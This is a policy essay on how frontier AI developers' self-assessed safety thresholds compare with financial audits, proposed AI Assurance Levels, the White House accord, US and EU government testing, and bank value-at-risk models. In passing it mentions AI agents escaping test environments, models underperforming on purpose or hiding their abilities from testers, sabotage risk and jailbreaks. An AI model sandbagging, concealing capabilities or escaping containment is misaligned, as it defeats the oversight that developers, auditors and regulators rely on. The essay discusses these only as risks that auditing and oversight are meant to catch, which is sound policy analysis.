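Outsiders can hold a company to the rules it publishes. Anthropic says its framework made safeguards a condition of launching a model, which pushed staff to build better filters for dangerous content. In October 2024 the company reported its own lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. After Anthropic rewrote the framework in 2026, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company revised them within six weeks.

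Critics are much less able to challenge a conclusion when they haven't seen the evidence for it. Anthropic also commissions an outside check roughly once a year, but this covers only whether staff followed the procedures, not whether they reached the right answer. A similar check on the gas contract would confirm that someone had approved the $2.80 figure, but not whether gas was likely to cost that much.

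### Safeguards without proof

The best evidence for letting developers judge their own models is that they have sometimes decided against their own interests. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model with its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could not show this about Claude Opus 4 for biological and chemical weapons, so it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

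OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it did not want to rely on that judgment alone. OpenAI gave up more in August in response to Astra. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also estimated the computing power needed for the new monitoring at about 20% of that used by the activity being monitored. OpenAI was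 responding partly to the Hugging Face break-in, and not only to an uncertain test result. Its caution about Astra proved right when, on September 1, Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive a Critical rating.

Enron never volunteered anything comparable, and these decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer will always find its model safe. But they are limited evidence. Anthropic says it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs" and that this may not be true of later levels. The public also hears about cautious decisions because companies announce them, while a mistaken judgment that a model has not yet reached a risk threshold may go unnoticed.

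The wording of the rule also mattered. In 2025 Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model was well short of the threshold, so doubt was enough to require them. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic treats the research threshold as met if it determines that the conditions hold, so doubt alone no longer automatically has that effect.

### Rewriting the threshold

The main objection to these arguments is that the company judging the model can also change the standard. In April 2025, OpenAI said it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

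A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere, OpenAI's restraint may prevent little harm and merely send customers to the less careful company. But OpenAI decides whether each condition holds, and one careless rival could lower the minimum for every developer with a similar clause. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, calls it an escape hatch.

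OpenAI was still using the framework containing the clause in 2026, calling it "the foundation" of its approach in May and applying it to Astra in September (OpenAI, 2026). By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had said it was rewriting the document, which mostly dates from 2023, because models were reaching its Critical thresholds. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

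Anthropic has revised its rules at sensitive moments too. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant threat came much more from many users getting round the safeguards than from a few employees stealing the model. The 2026 rewrite removed the general commitment to pause. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises that many people had based important decisions on.

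Anthropic reworded its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible. However, outsiders may be unable to tell an honest correction from a convenient one, and Anthropic's board approves the changes.

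Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 specialists in the autumn of 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Many of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below them. Some questioned whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

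### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The essay criticising the escape hatch is mainly about OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which requires either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. If "several" means six, the company could make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the second test. The essay puts the figure at roughly three years and contrasts the fivefold pace with Anthropic's doubling. It argues that the first test comes too late to be useful, because the model would already outperform the best human researchers.

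OpenAI does have an earlier threshold, called High, for a model that is as useful to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer would be. At that point it requires tighter security but doesn't require a halt.

The essay's objection about measurement is stronger. OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, say how to compare releases, or specify how many months count as several. The research group Epoch's estimate of the pace of efficiency gains in the early stage of training, one of the better-measured trends, ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The essay suggests that this much uncertainty might make a fivefold acceleration undetectable. A threefold range wouldn't obscure it completely, but recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which are harder to measure.

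OpenAI also certified the result itself. In its published safety assessment of GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none tested self-improvement. The essay proposes that an independent body make the decision, and that OpenAI halt when models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. That is about how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The essay concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but OpenAI would find it harder to reinterpret after seeing the results.

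Anthropic doesn't defend self-assessment as a permanent arrangement. It writes in its policy that the best system would probably have third parties govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Until then, it suggests, auditors and standards bodies could review those arguments under voluntary agreements.

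## The case for independent auditors

Listed companies must let outside auditors read their confidential records and publish an opinion on their accounts. Many people who distrust self-assessment want something similar for AI developers. The developer would still test its models and write its risk report, much as managers prepare a company's accounts, but an auditor with no stake in the result would check the work.

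### What a financial audit establishes

Managers who prepare accounts claim, for instance, that the stock in the warehouse exists, or that the 20-year gas contract is worth $19.6 million. Auditors gather evidence on these claims by counting the stock, writing to customers to confirm what they owe, and examining a sample of transactions. They also look at the company's internal controls, the routines meant to prevent errors and theft, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment. Then they decide whether the accounts comply with a shared standard, which for American companies is a set of rules called generally accepted accounting principles.

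The auditor's opinion offers *reasonable assurance* that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error big enough to change the decisions of people who rely on them. This gives high confidence but not certainty, because a sample can miss an error and managers who forge documents can fool a careful auditor. A cheaper review, common for quarterly accounts, offers only *limited assurance*, which means the reviewer noticed nothing wrong. Much of the public nevertheless believes that a clean opinion rules out fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this "expectations gap" among the profession's persistent problems.

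A clean opinion also does not mean that the business is safe. A company can lose money every year and still get one, as long as it reports the losses correctly. Companies have even more latitude with estimates. If the auditor of the gas contract thinks that any assumed cost from $2.70 to $2.90 is reasonable, she has to accept any value from $9.8 million to $29.5 million. She should be suspicious of a company that always picks the favourable end of the range, but no single choice breaks the rules.

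### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the fullest proposal for bringing this practice to AI. It has nearly 50 contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers' models and would presumably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

Under the proposal, auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its practices with any applicable standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

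Most outside assessors today examine a single model, usually with no more access than an ordinary customer has. Brundage and colleagues argue that such an assessment can be correct about the model and still mislead people about the company. A developer has many models at once, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good result for the best-known model reveals little about the others. That result may also soon be out of date, since staff can relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool without changing the model itself. A model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out when other software directs it through a long series of steps. And a company may protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights poorly guarded.

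The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument because OpenAI was still internally testing the models responsible. An auditor who examined only released products would have had no reason to look at them.

The auditors would also examine the developer's computing hardware and governance. Records of chip use could reveal a large training run that the developer had not disclosed. Interviews and records of past decisions could show whether staff follow the release procedure when a launch is late, and what pressure the writers of a safety document were under.

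### The AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can't do all of this in three weeks, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and time, and the conclusion depends less on the company's honesty.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; anything hidden on purpose |
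| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; full safety cases; interviews across departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
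| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits; several independent audit teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on the company's own statements for anything the tests don't cover. A typical finding would be that a three-week evaluation produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles limited assurance, and the proposal concedes that some other professions wouldn't call it an audit.

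An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests to see whether they give the same results, looks for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and checks that it is the same model customers use. She still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her. If she had been Enron's auditor instead of Andersen, she would probably have missed the company's oral promise to protect its bank from loss on the Blockbuster deal, but she would almost certainly have noticed that the video service had no customers.

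AAL-3 is the first level with systematic checks for deception, and it also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditors. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms treaties. One imagined use is checking an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's companies.

They recommend AAL-1 now for all frontier developers, meaning those within about a year of the best models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these. They consider METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models one of the first AAL-1 audits. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if somebody soon invested heavily in the technology.

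Rough estimates put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the upper levels at several million dollars a year. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000, so cost is unlikely to stop a leading AI developer from being audited. Giving auditors the access they need without exposing secrets is harder, and some of the tools needed for the upper levels don't exist yet.

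### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each made four commitments:

1. to establish internal controls on the safety of its models;
2. to have an internal team monitor risks and deal with those it finds;
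3. to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work;
4. to have an independent committee of its board oversee the findings and the company's response.

The industry had a large part in writing these terms. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Zuckerberg more modestly called the accord "a start" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*).

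The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord remains voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out.

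Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. The company could ask the auditor to help write them, but the auditor would then be partly assessing its own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

The accord's layers closely resemble those of a listed company:

| | Listed American company | Company that signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
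| Internal controls | Managers must assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts | The company designs its own controls and sets minimum standards for them by January 31 |
| Outside audit | The law requires one every year, against common accounting standards | The company hires an auditor by December 31, with no common standard and no date for a result |
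| Board committee | Independent directors appoint the auditor and oversee its work | An independent committee reviews the findings and aims to meet by January 31 |
| Supervision of auditors | A public board inspects audit firms and can punish them | No equivalent yet |
| Enforcement | The Securities and Exchange Commission can take the company and its managers to court | No penalties |

Enron had the first three layers in 2000, along with accounting standards and a regulator, but these safeguards failed. After the company collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect audit firms. The accord has the same three layers but no equivalent supervision of auditors.

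The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objected in November that it doesn't settle who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One developer could hire a demanding auditor with a broad remit while another hired the firm that had designed its controls and asked it to check very little, and both would have kept their promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent checks on their work.

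Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so the rules that Desai favours could bring it business and keep out less established competitors. A second commercial auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both auditors' commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the rules they propose, but the gap in the accord is still real. Brundage and colleagues had already asked for rules on independence in January, including new ways to pay auditors.

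### Auditing without accounting standards

Even if the auditor is independent, a sceptic could ask what it is supposed to measure. Accountants have rules for deciding whether a profit belongs in this year's accounts, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is "low".

Brundage and colleagues write that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Most existing laws require a developer to have a safety policy but say little about its content. That often leaves the developer's own safety framework as the standard, and the developer can rewrite it. An auditor checking only for compliance would have to pass a company that had relaxed its risk threshold the month before.

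The proposal is to build the standard gradually from laws, international standards, industry practice and the companies' own promises, with experts filling the gaps. The general aims should last, while the particular tests change as the models do. Fixed tests would soon be out of date, and developers would learn to pass them without making their models any safer. A body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, and governments would approve its standards. Until that body exists, the hope is that customers, investors and insurers will press companies to submit to credible audits.

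Some proponents of independent auditing want auditors to choose their own measures and to write down what would count as success before they see any results. This would help with the problem of developers moving their own thresholds, since a developer couldn't change the auditor's pass mark after a bad score.

One existing standard, AEF-1, covers the conduct of evaluators, including their independence and their freedom to choose methods. Desai welcomes a new product from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC that combines a conventional examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Both may be useful, but neither provides an agreed way to decide how much catastrophic risk is too much.

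The objection is weaker when an auditor is checking factual claims. An auditor doesn't need a theory of catastrophic risk to find out whether a developer ran the tests it described, left out unfavourable results or skipped a step before release. These are the main things an AAL-2 audit can establish, and outsiders generally can't check them themselves. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the tests, which goes further than Anthropic's yearly check on procedures.

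The objection that auditors lack a standard is much stronger against their final judgment. In one of the proposal's examples, the auditor concludes that it agrees with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. Without a standard, this is a second opinion, which is still worth having from someone with nothing to gain. But if the developer says "low" and the auditor says "moderate", neither can show that the other has broken a rule. Accounting has the same weakness where its standards give little guidance, as they did for the later years of Enron's energy contracts.

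An auditor can press a company to clarify a vague standard by refusing to approve it. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion when they lack the evidence for one, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds information without good reason. An auditor could similarly decline to say whether OpenAI's models have made a "generation" of improvement until the company defines the term. OpenAI would then have to define it or publish a report that visibly lacks the auditor's conclusion on that point.

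Audits of AI also go out of date faster than audits of accounts. Under the proposal, a finding would lapse automatically when the developer makes a material change to the model or its safeguards. Accountants have working rules for what counts as material, but nobody has yet agreed how much a model's abilities must change to trigger a new audit.

### Too few auditors

Few people understand how to test advanced models, and fewer also know enough about biological weapons, computer security or corporate governance to audit a whole company. Many of the most knowledgeable people work for the developers or own shares in them.

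Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for its parts. For example, a large accounting firm could examine governance while a testing organisation examined the models. Lead auditors could not own shares in the developer, but someone who had recently worked there might take on a narrow technical task after disclosing any conflict of interest. Universities could supply more people, since many researchers and graduate students already have the technical skills and might welcome the income. Accreditation at several levels would let newcomers do limited work while they learned.

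Small auditors also need some protection from lawsuits. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue for far more than the auditor had earned, which might lead auditors to turn down the riskiest models. The proposal would shield auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, while ensuring that accident victims can still hold someone responsible.

These replies are plausible over several years, but the accord allowed the six companies 28 days from the announcement of the deadlines to hire an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI may find it easy to comply because they already work with outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues had warned that demanding more audits than the profession can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. Established firms are already offering their services. The accounting firm EY was advising boards on the accord by early November,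 in Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). Such firms know how to examine controls and governance, but they would need to hire or borrow people who can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

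## The case for government limits and government testing

The White House accord asks six companies to hire auditors, but an auditor hired by a developer works for the developer. Enron's shareholders chose to buy its shares, whereas if a model helps somebody shut down a hospital's computers or spread a disease, most of the victims will have had no dealings with the developer or the auditor. A developer's owners can lose no more than they invested, however large the damage, so a risk that looks acceptable to them may be far too large for everyone else. On this view, a public authority should decide how much danger is acceptable, or at least be able to overrule the company.

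After AI agents had escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reports and a government with the power to investigate and respond. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants Congress to consider letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review. In a June statement protesting that the government had just blocked two of its deployments, Anthropic still wrote that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments". The specialists whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally wanted thresholds that government authorities could enforce, but didn't want governments alone to set them.

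Governments can set limits, run tests or require approval before release, and a single programme may combine all of these.

| Form of control | What the government does | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits written by the state | Sets the level at which a developer's duties begin | A limit on training compute in EU law; a classified American threshold for hacking ability |
| Tests run by the state | Has its own staff or experts examine the model | Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States; EU powers to demand access and fine companies that refuse |
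| Approval before release | Makes the developer wait for permission | No openly declared system in the United States or the EU, though American officials decided in practice when OpenAI could release one model widely |

### Limits on training compute

The simplest limit for a legislature to write is on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model could pose risks to the EU as a whole if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but may still release the model.

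Compute is easy to check because it depends on hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40% of that in practice:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A regulator can compare these numbers with purchase records, electricity bills and the chips' specifications. The developer can also calculate the total before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

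The total computing used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency doubled every year, in three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the operations, about 3.9 × 10²⁴, and stay below the EU's limit. It could also make a small model more capable by training it on a larger one's answers or giving it better tools afterwards. A huge model that had learned nothing about biology would be little use to someone making a biological weapon. Training compute is rather like the volume in the gas contract, where anyone can read that the sale is for 10 million units a year, but that figure doesn't determine whether the sale makes a profit or a loss.

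Some participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues valued compute limits because outsiders can verify them, while others thought the limits too easy to game. Participants widely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a model is unacceptably dangerous. Compute can still be used to select models for closer examination, whether or not the developer thinks they need it. Bank regulators use a similar backstop, a minimum capital requirement that applies even when a bank's internal model produces a lower figure.

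Before he joined the White House science office, Ball (2025) proposed with a co-author that the rules apply to large developers instead of particular models. A company that spends billions on AI research is easy to identify and couldn't escape such rules by training a smaller model.

### The June order and government testing

The American government has chosen to measure one dangerous ability of AI models directly. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

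The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. A leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days of government access, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

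The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model could help make a biological weapon or automate AI research. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order still lays the foundation for a mandatory system, because the government will have its own measure of when a model has become dangerous.

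Government testing began before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before release. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the American government, the British institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give many kinds of forbidden help.

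Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and of attacks on their own networks, which a private auditor would rarely have. They also don't depend on the developer for fees. But when testing is voluntary, the developer can decline to take part, and it decides what to do about the findings.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers.

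In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described a jailbreak, but only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the method essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down, but without a written explanation outsiders couldn't judge whether the government was exaggerating it.

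The models returned on July 1 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). By then OpenAI had changed its own plans, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On July 8 the administration reportedly gave OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly.

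The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. A developer that has watched the government shut off a rival's product can hardly treat the next request as optional. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Both seem right about the practical effect, at least for that summer, even though no rule required OpenAI to wait.

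The legal basis is weak. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay for the Harvard Law Review calls that law a "strained fit" for AI, partly because a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. A general permit system would need statutory support, and J. Benton Heath argues in Just Security that courts would quickly stop one that lacked it.

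### A seven-page secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for it. The group objects that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without outside oversight (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

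Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accepted that national security may justify withholding some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedures. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. In mid-October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

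At the end of October the administration declined to hand over the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index, which lists the framework as a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another 28 records identify for AI companies the partners that the government had cleared for early access to a model. Officials cited national security, confidential business information and, for some records, legal privilege.

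The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on those tasks while keeping its other hacking skills, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. The order also lets agencies share their assessments with developers, who may learn something useful. However, a critic in the LessWrong post points out that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance, and customers and voters learn nothing. Examiners routinely hide their questions while publishing the syllabus, the marking rules and the appeals procedure. The government could do the same, and its seven pages presumably contain at least some of that information.

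### The EU's powers and its 36 staff

The EU has given its regulators stronger formal powers under published rules. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Its main powers are to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but developers don't need approval before releasing a model.

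The European Commission can evaluate whether a model's provider meets its legal obligations or whether the model poses systemic risks. The draft procedures covered access to the model's weights, source code and API (PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*). The final regulation took effect on August 10. Under it, the Commission can appoint independent experts, and a company facing a fine can see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Refusing access can itself lead to a fine (European Commission's *Article 92* page).

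Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That could exceed the savings from skimping on tests, though perhaps not the profit from releasing a leading model several months early.

On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. They can use the EU's Code of Practice or another method to show that they comply.

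These are broad powers for a small staff. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Even the SEC, which had far more people, spent only three days on one of Enron's annual reports.

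The EU's best answer is that 36 people needn't test every model themselves, because they can hire experts for evaluations, concentrate on a few developers and use the threat of fines to get documents that a voluntary tester might never see. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. These measures should help, but the office still needs enough skilled staff to recognise a misleading answer, and developers and auditors want to hire the same people.

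### Old rules and political interests

A government that hires enough experts may still write rules that become outdated. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing tends to become a barrier that protects established companies, while standards that practitioners develop can adapt. Anthropic's revisions to its 2023 policy showed that voluntary rules can change quickly. A long approval process could also protect established companies, because a new company would find it harder to afford than Google would.

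Legislators can require developers to submit to testing but leave an agency to update the questions and pass marks, much as the June order leaves the hacking threshold to the NSA's director. But this gives the agency the same freedom to move the threshold that critics dislike in developers, and a classified threshold could change without outsiders noticing. Publishing the reason for each change, even without the technical details, would make it harder to change a threshold for convenience.

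Governments also have interests of their own. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could demand concessions, including over what its models may output. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models, the company had been in a legal dispute with the Defense Department since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate, but imagines an administration giving only one political party early access to a new model before an election.

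Political pressure can also favour leniency, since a government that buys AI for its armed forces or fears falling behind China has reasons to pass a risky model. Moving the final decision to a ministry takes the company's profit motive out of it, but officials may have their own motives for wanting a particular answer.

Supporters of public control reply that the law can constrain officials more openly than customers or shareholders can constrain a private company. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to require disclosure, allow a challenge in court, and possibly allow an override by Congress. Anthropic asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The EU's procedure for fines comes closer to this than the June directive did, because the company can see the evidence and answer it before the Commission decides. This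 procedure takes time, so a government facing an immediate danger would still need an emergency power. A short time limit on that power would force officials to produce their evidence soon or lift the restriction.

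## Whether banks' own risk estimates favoured the banks

Bank supervisors have strong legal powers, but since 1996 they have let large banks use internal models of their trading losses to set their required capital. A bank that reports less risk can take on more business with the same capital, or pay more to its shareholders. Outsiders can soon compare a bank's forecast of its trading losses with its actual losses, so researchers have been able to measure whether banks understated their risk.

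### Value at risk

Most large banks measure the risk of their trading with *value at risk* (VaR), the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as 1 in 100. Suppose a bank calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. The six largest losses are $31 million, $24 million, $19 million, $15 million, $12 million and $10 million. Losses exceeded $10 million on 5 of the 500 days, or 1 in 100, so the bank's VaR is $10 million. It would still be $10 million if the largest loss had been $310 million, because VaR doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are.

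Suppose that four of those five days fell in one rough month almost two years ago. A bank that used only the last 300 days would leave out those four, and its VaR might drop to $7 million. Both choices are defensible, since the longer record includes more kinds of trouble and the shorter one better reflects current markets.

The length of the record a bank uses to estimate its value at risk (VaR) affects how much capital it needs. Rules from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes minimum standards for international banks, required capital for trading losses of at least three times the ten-day VaR. Banks commonly get the ten-day figure by multiplying the daily one by the square root of 10, about 3.16. Under these rules, if a shorter record lowers a bank's daily VaR from $10 million to $7 million, its minimum capital falls from about $95 million to about $66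 million.

Regulators had reasons for accepting banks' own risk estimates. The Committee's first rules, from 1988, set a fixed capital charge for each of a few broad classes of assets, so a loan to a strong company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one. Fixed charges also worked badly for trading, where a bank that owns one company's shares and bets against a very similar company's is fairly safe. Large banks had already built models that allowed for such offsets, and in 1996 the Committee agreed to accept them. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, give a more basic reason. A large bank is so complex that outsiders can't observe its true risk at a reasonable cost, so they depend on what the bank tells them. AI developers defend self-assessment on much the same grounds.

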